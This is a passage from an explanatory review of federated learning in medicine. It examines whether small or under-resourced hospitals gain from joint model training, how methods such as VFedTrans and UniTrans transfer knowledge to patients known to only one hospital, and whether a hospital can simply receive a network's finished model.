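Sites whose patients mostly had mild COVID-19 also gained markedly, which is encouraging for places like Jinzhai, whose records had too few serious cases. But the researchers came from institutions such as Harvard Medical School, the University of Cambridge and the US National Institutes of Health, so their results are evidence about sites with few COVID-19 cases and only indirect evidence about sites with few resources.

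Peng, Luo and colleagues, in *Evaluation of federated learning variations for COVID-19 diagnosis using chest radiographs*, used data from 42 American and European hospitals, but grouped them into five health systems and trained the main model across three. At a 12-hospital system in Minnesota, the AUC rose from 0.944 with a local model to 0.951 with the federated one, a difference that could easily be chance. Sensitivity fell from 87% to 84%, and the false-positive rate also fell slightly. The researchers did not separate the 12 hospitals' results, so it is again unclear how any small hospital did.

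*Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, about 610,000 X-rays from five collections. The table gives the AUC of one type of network, averaged over six findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and the label "no abnormality".

| Collection | Training images | Local AUC | Joint AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
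| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 15,000 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 86,524 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 88,480 | 0.883 | 0.893 |
| CheXpert (US) | 128,356 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 170,153 | 0.828 | 0.827 |

The smallest collection gained most and the two largest gained nothing, as one would expect. But the smallest collection already had the highest AUC, and joint training put it further ahead. One possible reason for its high AUC is that people labelled its Vietnamese X-rays by hand, while software extracted the labels for the American X-rays from radiologists' reports. If the software made mistakes, even a perfect model would appear to make errors on those images. The difference in AUC between two collections therefore does not measure the difference in their patients' care.

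The averages also hide losses on single findings. In the CheXpert collection, the AUC fell from 0.764 to 0.738 for pneumonia but rose from 0.873 to 0.881 for fluid around the lungs. A hospital that mainly wants help with pneumonia could lose from joining a network even if the average result is unchanged.

### Simulated poor hospitals

Because real under-resourced hospitals rarely appear in this research, some researchers simulate them. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) divides patients from the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, into four simulated hospitals whose patients differ in age. The joint model was more accurate than the local model at all four.

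| Simulated hospital | Cases | Local accuracy | Joint accuracy | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cleveland" | 242 | 82.5% | 86.3% | 3.8 |
| "Hungary" | 205 | 78.2% | 84.7% | 6.5 |
| "VA Long Beach" | 160 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 9.5 |
| "Switzerland" | 98 | 74.8% | 83.2% | 8.4 |

These results would satisfactorily answer three of the four questions. The researchers used a local baseline and reported figures for each hospital. The gap between the largest and smallest hospitals fell from 7.7 points to 3.1 without the largest doing worse.

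These figures are weak evidence, however. The dataset has only 293 complete records, but the cases in the table add up to 705, so the average patient must belong to more than two "hospitals". Each simulated hospital chose its own test patients, so another could have trained on the same people. This would inflate the joint model's accuracy more than the local models', because the joint model learns from all four hospitals. The paper also gives two different averages for the local models, 78% in its main results and 91.65% elsewhere. If the higher figure is right, joining lowered these hospitals' accuracy, since the joint model reached only 85%.

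Raj, Morley and Eslami (2024) simulated poor equipment in *Federated Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors can see it in a photograph of the back of the eye. A reliable model would be valuable in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 2.5 eye doctors per million people, compared with 57 in the United States.

The researchers treated three public collections of photographs, from China, California and India, as three hospitals. The Indian collection was the smallest, with 3,357 images, which the researchers compressed to lower their quality. The Chinese hospital's model graded 55% of these images correctly, and the Californian hospital's model graded 64% correctly. The federated model graded 91% correctly and also did better than the Indian hospital's own model. The gain came from training on both good and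 poor images.

The gap did not close, as the federated model was wrong on about 9% of the Indian images, compared with 3% of the Chinese and 4% of the Californian ones. The accuracies may also be too high overall, since the same type of network was only 79% accurate on the Chinese images in the researchers' preliminary test.

Compressing retinal photographs to simulate poor equipment understates the problem. Compression removes fine detail, but skilled staff took the originals with good cameras. At a clinic without trained staff, part of the retina may be out of the frame or too dark to see. Simulations that used the same kind of compression on breast cancer slides have the same weakness.

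### Gains that nobody measured

Some papers trained no model at any small hospital but still conclude that small hospitals benefit. Makhanov and colleagues, who divided breast ultrasound images among eight simulated hospitals, are unusually open about this. They expect the smallest hospital to gain most because it has 847 images and the network has 15,847. But they trained no local models and tested the joint model on one shared set of images. They acknowledge that this expectation is based on dataset sizes, and they call a direct comparison at each hospital a high priority for future work.

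Having little data does not guarantee that a hospital will gain. Augsburg had the fewest patients of the five intensive care databases, but its AUC fell by 0.03. Reported sizes can also be inconsistent. Makhanov and colleagues suggest that some of their hospitals may have fewer than 150 images of the rarest class, but the lowest number in their own counts is about 235.

A shared test set causes a similar problem in a study of real hospitals. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* describes a network that trained a model to outline areas in tissue images without moving the images out of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig. The federated model did better than each site's local model and slightly better than one trained on pooled images. But the researchers compared all the models on the same test images, so the results show which model is best overall and don't show how much patients in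 any one city gained.

The table applies the four questions to the main studies.

| Study | Local models for comparison? | Results for each hospital? | Hospitals of different levels? | What happened to the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Hardly, 98.1% of cases academic | Almost certainly shrank |
| Wichmann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Varied, but the study compares them by size and region | Probably shrank, with some losses |
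| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | Yes | By database | No | Almost unchanged, all lost |
| Flores and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not compared by level | Unclear |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes, for one system | By health system | Not compared by level | Unclear |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Yes | By collection | Not compared by level | Smallest was already ahead |
| Heart disease simulation | Yes, but contradictory | Yes | No, one clinic | Shrank, if the figures are right |
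| Raj and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Simulated | Remained, with 9% of images wrong against 3–4% |
| Makhanov and colleagues | No | No | No, simulated | Not measured |

### Few patients with missing features

Under-resourced hospitals have few cases and often lack some of the measurements a model uses, but these studies mostly avoided the second problem. Cao and colleagues excluded operations without blood results from before surgery or monitor readings during it. Wichmann and colleagues used 22 features that all 21 hospitals routinely collect, such as age, temperature and a blood count. That choice was sensible, and their study shows that a network can help small hospitals using cheap, common tests. It doesn't show what happens when only the large hospitals have the useful test.

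Sheikhalishahi and colleagues dropped every episode with less than 30% of its values recorded. This removed 7% of episodes in Amsterdam and 87% in Bern, where machines record vital signs every few minutes and create far more episodes. Across the American hospitals, 99% of the values for albumin, a blood protein, were missing, compared with 42% in Boston.

The heart disease researchers could have studied real hospitals with poorer records, because their public dataset also includes patients from Budapest, Zurich and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. In those patients' records, 40% to 95% of the values for important features, such as cholesterol, are missing. The researchers kept only the Cleveland patients and named three of their simulated hospitals after the ones they had left out.

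## Can a patient known to only one hospital benefit from records held at another?

A single-hospital patient can benefit if another hospital's records improve the model that her own hospital uses. She can't benefit as much as a shared patient, who has records at both hospitals, because the other hospital has no records of her. Several research groups have developed methods that learn from shared patients and apply the results to single-hospital patients. In tests, the newer methods were more accurate than local models, by between a fraction of a percentage point and eight points. But the researchers created their "hospitals" by dividing up single datasets, and real shared patients probably differ from other patients in ways that these tests don't capture.

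### Why ordinary vertical learning leaves out single-hospital patients

In the earlier example of six women with ovarian masses, vertical federated learning trains one model on the district hospital's weight records and the teaching hospital's CA125 levels for patients 3 and 4. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, describes the usual steps:

1. The hospitals work out which patients they share.
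2. Each hospital runs its own part of the model, which turns a shared patient's local features into a short list of numbers, called a representation. It sends this list to the hospital that has the labels.
3. The hospital with the labels combines the lists into a prediction and compares it with the patient's actual diagnosis.
4. It tells each hospital how a small change in its numbers would have changed the error. Each hospital adjusts its part of the model, and they return to step 2.

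The finished model has the form:

ŷ = f(φ₁(x₁), φ₂(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the patient's features at the district and teaching hospitals, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two hospitals' parts of the model, and f combines their outputs into the prediction ŷ. Patient 1 has only been to the district hospital, so she has no x₂ and the model can't make a prediction for her. Training it on more shared patients wouldn't change that.

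Even when both hospitals hold records on a patient, each has to do its part of the calculation at the time of diagnosis, which the survey calls collaborative inference. If the connection to the teaching hospital fails, the district doctor gets no prediction. A patient known to only one hospital needs a model that supports isolated inference, in which a hospital can make predictions alone.

### How many patients do hospitals share?

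In the largest American count, 82.1% of patients had records at only one member of PCORnet, a research network of health systems and insurers. The share was 90.5% among patients with a visit in 2018 or 2019. Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues (2022) reported these figures in *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap*, after matching the records of about 138 million patients across 61 members. The true share of single-hospital patients could be lower, because people may also have visited hospitals outside the network. It could also be higher, because some patients with two records had one at a health system and the other at an insurer.

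Two members typically had no patients in common. Of the 1,830 possible pairs among the 61 members, only 41 shared more than 10% of either member's patients or more than 75,000 people. Eighteen of those 41 were pairs of unaffiliated health systems close to each other. *Establishing a framework for privacy-preserving record linkage* describes an earlier pilot in which 99.9% of 3.1 million patients were found at only one of four sites, although the organisers had chosen sites where they expected some overlap.

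Small hospitals can share far more of their patients with a large hospital nearby. Tumusiime, Rudov and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying the REACHnet Multi-State EHR-Based Network for Disease Surveillance (MENDS) node*, linked the records of adults at five health systems in Louisiana and Texas. Among systems near each other, roughly 30% to 60% of a small system's patients also had records at the large one, but only 11% to 14% of the large system's patients had records at a small one. Two Texas systems that serve different parts of the state shared less than 1% of their patients.

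At these rates, a small hospital with 10,000 patients would share 3,000 to 6,000 of them with a large neighbour, but only 15 to 75 with a distant partner. The systems in this study were mostly in metropolitan areas. A remote hospital that refers many patients to one centre might share more patients with it than the distance suggests.

Matching patients also introduces errors. According to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, about 5% to 10% of records in hospital systems are duplicates, mostly because of mistakes at registration. A wrong match would train a vertical model on one woman's scan and another woman's blood test.

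### VFedTrans, step by step

Huang and colleagues proposed VFedTrans in 2023 for patients whom ordinary vertical learning leaves out. The district hospital learns from the patients it shares with the teaching hospital how the two hospitals' features relate, then applies what it learned to its other patients.

To match patients, the hospitals first use private set intersection, a technique that identifies the patients they share without revealing the rest. PCORnet handled a similar problem by turning combinations of name, sex and date of birth into codes that nobody can reverse. Marsolo and colleagues treated two records as belonging to the same person if most of the available codes agreed. In a test with one insurer, a single code made from full name, sex and date of birth worked almost as well as all six codes.

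**Combining the records behind masks.** Suppose S₁ is a table of the shared patients' features at the district hospital, with one row per patient, and S₂ is the same for the teaching hospital. Placed side by side, they form a joint table S. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into three:

S = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of U corresponds to a pattern across both hospitals' features, and each row gives one patient's scores on those patterns. Σ holds the strength of each pattern, and V shows which features each pattern involves. The district hospital wants U, but neither hospital may see the other's table.

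A trusted party therefore creates two random tables, A and B, that act as masks. They are orthogonal, which means that multiplying by the transpose (the table with its rows and columns swapped) undoes the mask, so AᵀA = I, the identity. B has one row for each feature, and the trusted party divides it into B₁ for the district hospital's features and B₂ for the teaching hospital's. Both hospitals receive A and their own part of B. They send A S₁ B₁ and A S₂ B₂ to a server, which adds them:

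A S₁ B₁ + A S₂ B₂ = A S B = (A U) Σ (Bᵀ V)ᵀ

The right-hand side is itself a singular value decomposition. When the server decomposes the masked table, it therefore gets Û = A U, and the strengths in Σ are unchanged. It returns Û to the district hospital, which removes the mask:

Aᵀ Û = Aᵀ A U = U

(Huang and colleagues write the two masked tables side by side instead of adding them, which gives the same U.)

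For example, suppose two shared patients have one measurement at each hospital. The masks are A = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6] and B = [0.8, 0.6; −0.6, 0.8], with a semicolon between rows.

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| District hospital's measurements | 2 | 1 |
| Teaching hospital's measurements | 1 | 2 |
| District hospital sends | 0.32, 0.24 | 1.76, 1.32 |
| Teaching hospital sends | 0.60, −0.80 | −1.20, 1.60 |
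| Server adds them | 0.92, −0.56 | 0.56, 2.92 |
| Main pattern, as the server finds it | −0.14 | 0.99 |
| Main pattern, after the district hospital removes the mask | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The main pattern here is the overall level of the two measurements. Both patients have a total of 3, so they get the same score, but the server can't see that the scores match. This protection depends on the server following the rules and on nobody giving it the masks.

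**Training an encoder.** The district hospital now has the joint scores uᵢ of each shared patient, but not of patient 1. It trains an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a patient's local features xᵢ into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the features from that list. The loss depends on the kind of patient:

shared patient: L_recons(xᵢ) + θ · |Enc(xᵢ) − uᵢ|

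single-hospital patient: L_recons(xᵢ)

L_recons measures the decoder's error in reconstructing the features. The extra term for shared patients is the distance between the encoder's output and the joint scores. Minimising this distance trains the encoder to approximate, from local features alone, the scores that would be computed from both hospitals' records. The weight θ sets how much this term counts, and Huang and colleagues used 0.001 with their standard autoencoder.

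The district hospital runs the encoder on its single-hospital patients and adds the output to their original features. It then trains an ordinary diagnostic model on the combined features, using its own labels. It can do this for any disease it has labels for, without contacting the teaching hospital again, even for new patients. This helps remote hospitals with poor connections.

### What UniTrans adds

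VFedTrans includes the joint scores only in the loss for shared patients. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UniTrans*, argue that this weakens the transfer to single-hospital patients. They also point out that the two groups can come from different parts of a hospital. For example, the shared patients may mostly have chronic diseases such as diabetes, while the single-hospital patients come from surgery and have different features and diagnoses.

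UniTrans starts with the same masked decomposition, then compares each single-hospital patient with all the shared patients through a mechanism called cross-attention:

Z = softmax(P Kᵀ / √d) K, where K = U Φ

P is the encoder's output for the single-hospital patients, and K holds the shared patients' joint scores. Φ is a table of learned numbers that converts the scores into the same format as P, and d is the number of local features. The softmax function turns the similarities between patients into weights that add up to 1.

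Suppose patient 1 has a similarity of 1.1 to patient 3 and 0 to patient 4, both of whom are shared patients. Patient 3 is more similar to her and so gets a weight of 0.75, while patient 4 gets 0.25. If the converted joint score is 0.8 for patient 3 and 0.4 for patient 4, patient 1's score is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The loss also rewards the encoder for producing numbers that are informative about Z:

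L = L_recons − λ · MI(P, Z)

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A separate neural network estimates it, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. UniTrans uses no labels from the shared patients. Z is calculated from P, so the two would be related even if the teaching hospital's records contained nothing useful. A rise in mutual information therefore doesn't prove that any medical knowledge has been transferred. Better predictions would be stronger evidence.

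### Results against local models

Both papers report higher accuracy than local models for every kind of model tested. The table shows some of the results. XGBoost is a widely used method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method | What the model predicts | Kind of model | Local | With transfer | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFedTrans | Length of stay, MIMIC-III | Random forest | 77.15% | 79.10% | 1.95 |
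| VFedTrans | Length of stay, MIMIC-III | XGBoost | 79.40% | 80.42% | 1.02 |
| VFedTrans | Whether a breast lump is cancer | Random forest | 91.00% | 92.53% | 1.53 |
| UniTrans | Length of stay, MIMIC-III | XGBoost | 77.24% | 80.80% | 3.56 |
| UniTrans | Cardiovascular disease | XGBoost | 66.32% | 71.32% | 5.00 |
| UniTrans | Type of tumour, from gene activity | XGBoost | 92.50% | 98.75% | 6.25 |
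| UniTrans | Risk of heart attack | XGBoost | 58.28% | 66.20% | 7.92 |
| UniTrans | Sepsis within six hours | XGBoost | 79.03% | 84.25% | 5.22 |

The best-known result for VFedTrans is for predicting which of four length-of-stay categories a patient falls into, not for diagnosis. It uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the transfer. With a random forest, VFedTrans reached 79.10%, slightly below the 79.40% of an XGBoost model that used no other hospital's records, so a district hospital would have done just as well by switching models.

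The breast cancer result is closer to the real problem, but the dataset has only 569 samples. The simulated district hospital had 300 patients and used a fifth of its data for testing. A gain of 1.5 points is therefore less than one of the 60 test patients, although Huang and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

Other results from the VFedTrans tests are more encouraging. Accuracy rose with the number of shared patients and the number of features at the teaching hospital. Training towards the joint scores helped more when the district hospital had fewer features of its own, as is the case at most under-resourced hospitals.

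UniTrans gained more, and on sepsis it beat VFedTrans by 1.15 points. As the number of partner hospitals rose from one to nine, VFedTrans became less accurate, apparently because the partners supplied overlapping information. UniTrans, which has an extra training step that encourages each partner's encoder to learn something different, remained accurate.

The largest gain in the table comes from the heart attack dataset, which is synthetic. For sepsis, Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, which is misleading when a disease is rare, and they don't say how many patients developed sepsis.

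### Earlier methods can make predictions worse

Earlier transfer methods mostly relied on the shared patients' labels. In federated transfer learning (FTL), two hospitals convert their different features into a common format, using shared patients as a guide and one hospital's labels for training. VFL-Infer trains a joint model on the shared patients, then a local model to imitate its predictions. FedCVT estimates patients' missing features and labels. FedHSSL instead trains its encoders without labels, as VFedTrans and UniTrans do.

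Using labels can backfire if the shared patients have different diagnoses from everyone else. The UniTrans researchers tested this with microscope images of blood cells, some from patients with leukaemia, and with chest X-rays of people with and without pneumonia. The shared group had images from only one class, while the single-hospital group had both.

| Method | What it learns from shared patients | Leukaemia | Pneumonia |
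|---|---|---|---|
| UniTrans | Joint scores | 80.48% | 90.22% |
| FedHSSL | Encoders trained without labels | 79.84% | 89.65% |
| VFedTrans | Joint scores | 79.24% | 89.23% |
| Local model | Nothing | 78.12% | 88.84% |
| FedCVT | Estimated features and guessed labels | 70.24% | 74.35% |
| FTL | A common format, trained with labels | 67.85% | 72.43% |
| VFL-Infer | The joint model's predictions | 62.29% | 70.21% |

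The three methods that use the shared patients' labels did far worse than the local model. For leukaemia, FTL lowered accuracy from 78.12% to 67.85%. This is understandable, since a model trained on one class does not learn to predict any other. The test is extreme, but a district hospital that referred only women with probable cancer would face nearly the same conditions.

The methods that avoid labels outperformed the local model by 0.4 to 2.4 points, but the other methods fell short of it by much more. For a hospital, avoiding the harmful methods matters more than picking the best of the top three.

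The test's simulated hospitals were also unrealistic, because each of the two held half of every shared image, and real hospitals don't split pictures of blood cells between them. The leukaemia images came from only 118 patients, so cells from the same person could easily have been in both the training and test images, which would make every method look better.

### What the encoder can't know

When a district hospital applies VFedTrans or UniTrans to patient 1, the encoder uses only her local features. Its output, like an imputed test result, adds no new information about her, so neither method can overcome the limit set by her missing features.

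The encoder can still help a model learn faster. Suppose a high CA125 level tends to go with a particular combination of weight loss and width of mass. A hospital with 50 labelled patients might never find that combination. The encoder can learn it from the shared patients without any labels, because their CA125 levels are on record, and then supply it to the model as a ready-made feature.

If this is how the methods work, they should help most when labels are scarce. When the UniTrans researchers repeated their tests with only a tenth of the labels, the gain over the local model grew for both kinds of image and for the synthetic heart patients. It shrank on the other four datasets, including from 5.2 to 1.4 points for sepsis and from 6.3 to 2.6 for the type of tumour. Perhaps the models for those four had too few labels to use the extra features.

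The gains with all the labels are also hard to explain. For sepsis, the local model trained on about 24,000 labelled patients with only five features each. With that much data, a good model should already predict nearly as well as those features allow, so an encoder that adds no information shouldn't raise accuracy by five points. The local models may have been weaker than they needed to be, even though the researchers searched for the best settings. Independent researchers would need to repeat the tests to find out.

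The final step of both methods needs local labels, and under-resourced hospitals would usually have far fewer than these tests used. Even the test with a tenth of the labels had 2,400 labelled patients for sepsis, whereas a district hospital might see 30 women with ovarian masses a year. A hospital without a pathologist may have hardly any labels.

Neither paper tests whether a single-hospital patient gains more from an encoder than from the most obvious alternative, a model trained by horizontal learning on the features hospitals share. Hospitals could train such a model, for example with federated averaging, without matching any patients. The two simulated hospitals in the intensive care tests had no features in common, but real hospitals nearly always share some, such as age and routine blood tests.

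### Shared patients are not a random sample

In the UniTrans tests on patient records, the researchers chose the shared and single-hospital patients at random from the same dataset, so the encoder learned from people like those it was used for. In real networks, people may become shared patients because a doctor refers them for a serious illness, because they live near both hospitals, or because they can pay for the journey.

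This matters most when the reason for referral isn't recorded. Suppose 100 women at the district hospital have the same recorded age, weight and width of mass. Their doctor notices that 20 of them look unwell and refers those 20 to the teaching hospital, but doesn't write down how they looked. The 20 have an average CA125 level of 200 units, while the other 80 would average 30 if they were tested. The encoder learns only from the 20 with results, so it treats all women with this record, including the 80 who weren't referred, as having levels of about 200. The true average for all 100 is 64.

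More shared patients wouldn't correct this error, because the doctor would select them in the same way. The problem would be milder if the doctor had referred women based only on recorded features. For example, if every woman with a mass wider than five centimetres went to the teaching hospital, the encoder would be right about large masses but would have to extrapolate to small ones.

VFedTrans and UniTrans have some protection against a misleading encoder. They keep the original features and train the final model on the single-hospital patients' own labels, so the model can learn to ignore the encoder's added features if they don't help. But it needs enough labels to learn this.

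The proportion of shared patients was also unrealistically high, at least for VFedTrans. In its intensive care test, 4,000 of the simulated district hospital's 5,000 patients (80%) were shared, a higher proportion than any small system near a large one had in the Louisiana and Texas study. In the corresponding UniTrans test, the proportion was 25%.

Huang and colleagues' concern for people confined to one hospital implies that patients shared between hospitals are better off, and the older Americans whose two hospitals exchanged records did live in metropolitan areas more often. But going to several hospitals can also be a sign of disadvantage. In *Super fragmented*, a study of Americans with very frequent hospital stays, over half used more than one hospital in a year and over a fifth used at least three. Those who used several were more likely to be non-white, to have little or no insurance,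 or to have been homeless during the year.

Shared patients may also be sicker because of how they receive care. *Healthcare fragmentation, multimorbidity, potentially inappropriate medication, and mortality*, a nationwide Danish study, links care spread over many providers with worse outcomes. It is only indirect evidence about hospitals, because they accounted for 13% to 17% of patients' contacts. Whether a vertical network favours the better-off depends on who moves between its hospitals. It could leave out a poor farmer who can reach only one hospital and include a homeless person who has been to four.

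### Tests on real hospitals

No published study seems to have tested this kind of transfer on single-hospital patients at real, linked hospitals. In 2021, Cha, Sung and Park simulated vertical learning in *Implementing Vertical Federated Learning Using Autoencoders* by dividing up three existing datasets, one of them a collection of American intensive care records. In late 2026, *Hybrid one-shot and vertical federated learning framework for privacy-preserving brain tumor classification* still used this approach, dividing the features of one dataset among imaginary institutions.

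A recent review, *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, reports that real demonstrations of vertical learning in eye care "remain sparse" and that most of the evidence concerns horizontal learning. Another, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, recommends vertical learning for institutions with many patients in common, but most pairs of institutions in PCORnet share too few.

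Some newer methods are meant for hospitals that share few patients. *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026) describes one that needs only one exchange between hospitals. The method performed as well as established vertical methods when every record had a match, and beat them by up to five percentage points as more matches were missing. The test used standard collections of small photographs, not patient records.

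Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that very few vertical systems are in real use in any field. They searched a collection of databases taken from Wikidata, a public store of facts, for pairs that could train a model together. Only 0.2% of the pairs matched completely, and another 3.5% matched in part. Hospital databases should match better because they record names and dates of birth, but most vertical methods assume a complete match.

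Another option is to avoid matching patients. In *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning of Latent Patient Representations from Multi-Institutional EHRs*, Yan and Viswanathan (2026) have each hospital send only summaries, such as how often each item appears in its records, and use these to build a common way of describing patients. In simulations, the method performed nearly as well as pooling the records and better than using one hospital's data alone. On real records of stroke patients from several facilities, it identified clinically distinct groups. This could help a small hospital's patients even if no patient has visited two hospitals, although grouping patients isn't the same as diagnosing them.

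The Austrian project described in *Health data space nodes for privacy-preserving linkage of medical data* comes closer to what a real test would need, because its heart failure registry links hospital records, home monitoring data and the national register of deaths. Researchers could hide one source for some patients and check how well a model performs without it. Even that wouldn't show how the model performs on people who never entered the registry.

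A proper test would train the encoder on patients who really went to two hospitals, then measure accuracy among those who went to one. PCORnet has the technology to link such patients, but its rules make the test difficult. Marsolo and colleagues kept the matching codes and the clinical data with separate teams and had to destroy the patient-level dataset after their analysis. American hospitals can look up a patient's outside records to treat that patient but can't use those records for research.

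## Must a small hospital join the network, or only receive the finished model?

A small hospital can often get most of a network's benefit by using the finished model without helping to train it. In a study of prostate cancer, hospitals with fewer than about 200 patients gained very little more by joining the network. Using the finished model works less well when the hospital's patients differ from the members' patients, or when the hospital can't record the features the model needs. This approach also depends on large hospitals continuing to train a model that may do little for their own patients.

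A hospital with 100 cases barely changes the shared model, so the others lose almost nothing when it stays out of the network and only receives the finished model. This is called free-riding in papers, a term that fits small hospitals badly.

### Prostate cancer at 11 sites

Doctors confirm prostate cancer with a biopsy, which can cause bleeding or severe infection and often finds no cancer or only a low-risk one. *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models* (Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues, 2025) tested models that estimate a man's risk beforehand, so that some men can avoid the biopsy.

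The researchers gathered 14 public datasets from 10 countries and left out the two smallest as clinically unsuitable. The 75 Finnish patients had all already been diagnosed with low-risk cancer, and the 55 Turkish patients all had the same intermediate score on their scans. The researchers also merged two Korean datasets from the same hospital, which left 11 sites with 5,624 patients, from 133 at the British site to 1,640 at the Spanish one.

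The model is a logistic regression with only eight coefficients. It uses a man's age, his blood level of the protein PSA, the size of his prostate and the score radiologists give his MRI scan.

To estimate how well a hospital would do by receiving without contributing, the researchers used leave-silo-out testing (a silo is one hospital's data):

1. Set aside one hospital, such as the Italian one.
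2. Train a joint model at the other ten with federated averaging.
3. Test that model on the Italian patients and record the AUC.
4. Do the same for each of the other hospitals, then average the 11 AUCs.

For the other options, each hospital used 80% of its patients for training and 20% for testing. The researchers repeated this with 10,000 random splits.

| Option | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.847 |
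| Joining (federated model) | 0.842 |
| Local model | 0.840 |
| Receiving without contributing | 0.839 |

On average, the best and worst options differ by 0.008, or eight in every thousand pairs of one ill and one well patient, but the results vary with hospital size. At the three smallest sites, which each had fewer than 200 patients to train on, joining was only marginally better than receiving. At the three largest, the federated model was significantly worse than the local one.

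Kazlouski and colleagues then varied how many of its own patients each hospital used. At about 250 patients, joining the network became noticeably better than only receiving its model, but local models also overtook the federated model at that point, so the hospital did better alone. They conclude that a hospital should use the network's model until it has about 250 patients with known outcomes, then train its own, and may never need to join.

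The figure of 250 is rough, because only four of the 11 sites had more than 250 patients to train on. The study used gathered datasets, with no real network between the hospitals, and covered one disease. All the patients had MRI scores, so the results provide little evidence about a district hospital without a scanner, which couldn't use any of these models.

### Why a small hospital's records add so little

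The formula that Donahue and Kleinberg use for estimating averages gives the same pattern. Suppose a network has N cases, with nᵢ at hospital i. As before, μ measures how much patients vary within a hospital and σ² how much the hospitals' true values vary. A hospital that contributes nothing and uses the joint estimate has an expected squared error of:

μ/N + σ² · (1 + Σᵢ nᵢ² / N²)

A hospital working alone with n cases has an error of μ/n. The table assumes μ = 10, σ² = 1 and a network of ten hospitals with 25 cases each.

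| Hospital's own cases | Alone | Receiving | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

Receiving the finished model gives a hospital with five cases about 95% of the improvement it would get from joining. Joining helps more as the hospital's caseload grows, but from about ten cases the hospital does better training only on its own data. In a large network, the error for a hospital that only receives the model is close to σ², so local training becomes more accurate at about μ/σ² cases.

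The finished model should come from several hospitals. If only one hospital with 25 cases had trained it, the receiving hospital's error would be 2.4, and a hospital with five cases would do better training a model on its own data.

### Why other studies found gains everywhere

The ratio μ/σ² may also explain why Cao and colleagues found that no hospital did best with a local model. Their models used 426 features, so each hospital had to learn far more than eight coefficients from its cases. The most severe kidney injury followed only 2.5% of operations, so a hospital with 250 operations would have about six examples. The hospitals were also alike, which keeps σ² small.

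Other studies point the same way:

- **Size of the model.** In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, three American health systems trained a model with 77 million parameters to predict events in intensive care. Local training became competitive only after about 3,000 patients. The researchers advise hospitals with little data to start from a shared model and rely more on local training as their records grow.
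- **Rarity.** *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that hospitals with few deaths gained most from joint training to predict deaths. The average AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.868.
- **Personalisation.** In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres in England did better with a personalised federated model than alone, and the average AUC rose from 0.845 to 0.872.

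These gains are relative to local models, so they don't show that a hospital had to join the network to get them. Cao and colleagues' shared models also did well at four outside hospitals that had contributed nothing.

### When staying out costs more

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) compared joining the network with only receiving the finished model at real hospitals, including four with heart disease patients, in Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach. Leaving one hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 percentage points for heart disease and up to 42.0 points for skin images from six centres.

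These are the worst cases across many ways of combining models, and the method explains part of the loss. The 34.4-point loss, in Hungary, came from a rule that discards the highest and lowest value of each parameter to guard against faulty models. Without Hungary, only three hospitals remained, so the rule kept one value for each parameter instead of averaging several.

In other studies, a hospital seems to lose less by only receiving the finished model. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* trained models at four centres and tested them at a fifth. The AUC for delirium after surgery was about 0.725 at the four centres and 0.70 at the fifth, and for kidney injury 0.78 and 0.74. The fifth centre's AUCs may be lower only because its patients were harder to rank by risk. *Federated machine learning for predicting acute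 kidney injury in critically ill patients* tested a model from a single Taiwanese hospital at four others. The AUC was about 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.760 to 0.865 at the others, where joint training improved it only slightly.

The most relevant evidence for poor hospitals comes from Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*. They used about 130,000 children's visits to 92 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda, and kept 18 facilities out of training. Their model consists of small modules, one for each feature and each diagnosis. A facility runs only the modules for what it records, so it never has to estimate a missing result.

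At the 18 outside facilities, the modular model had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary federated model. This measure is higher when a model finds ill patients with few false alarms. Both models did better than local models borrowed from other facilities and the modular model trained on pooled records.

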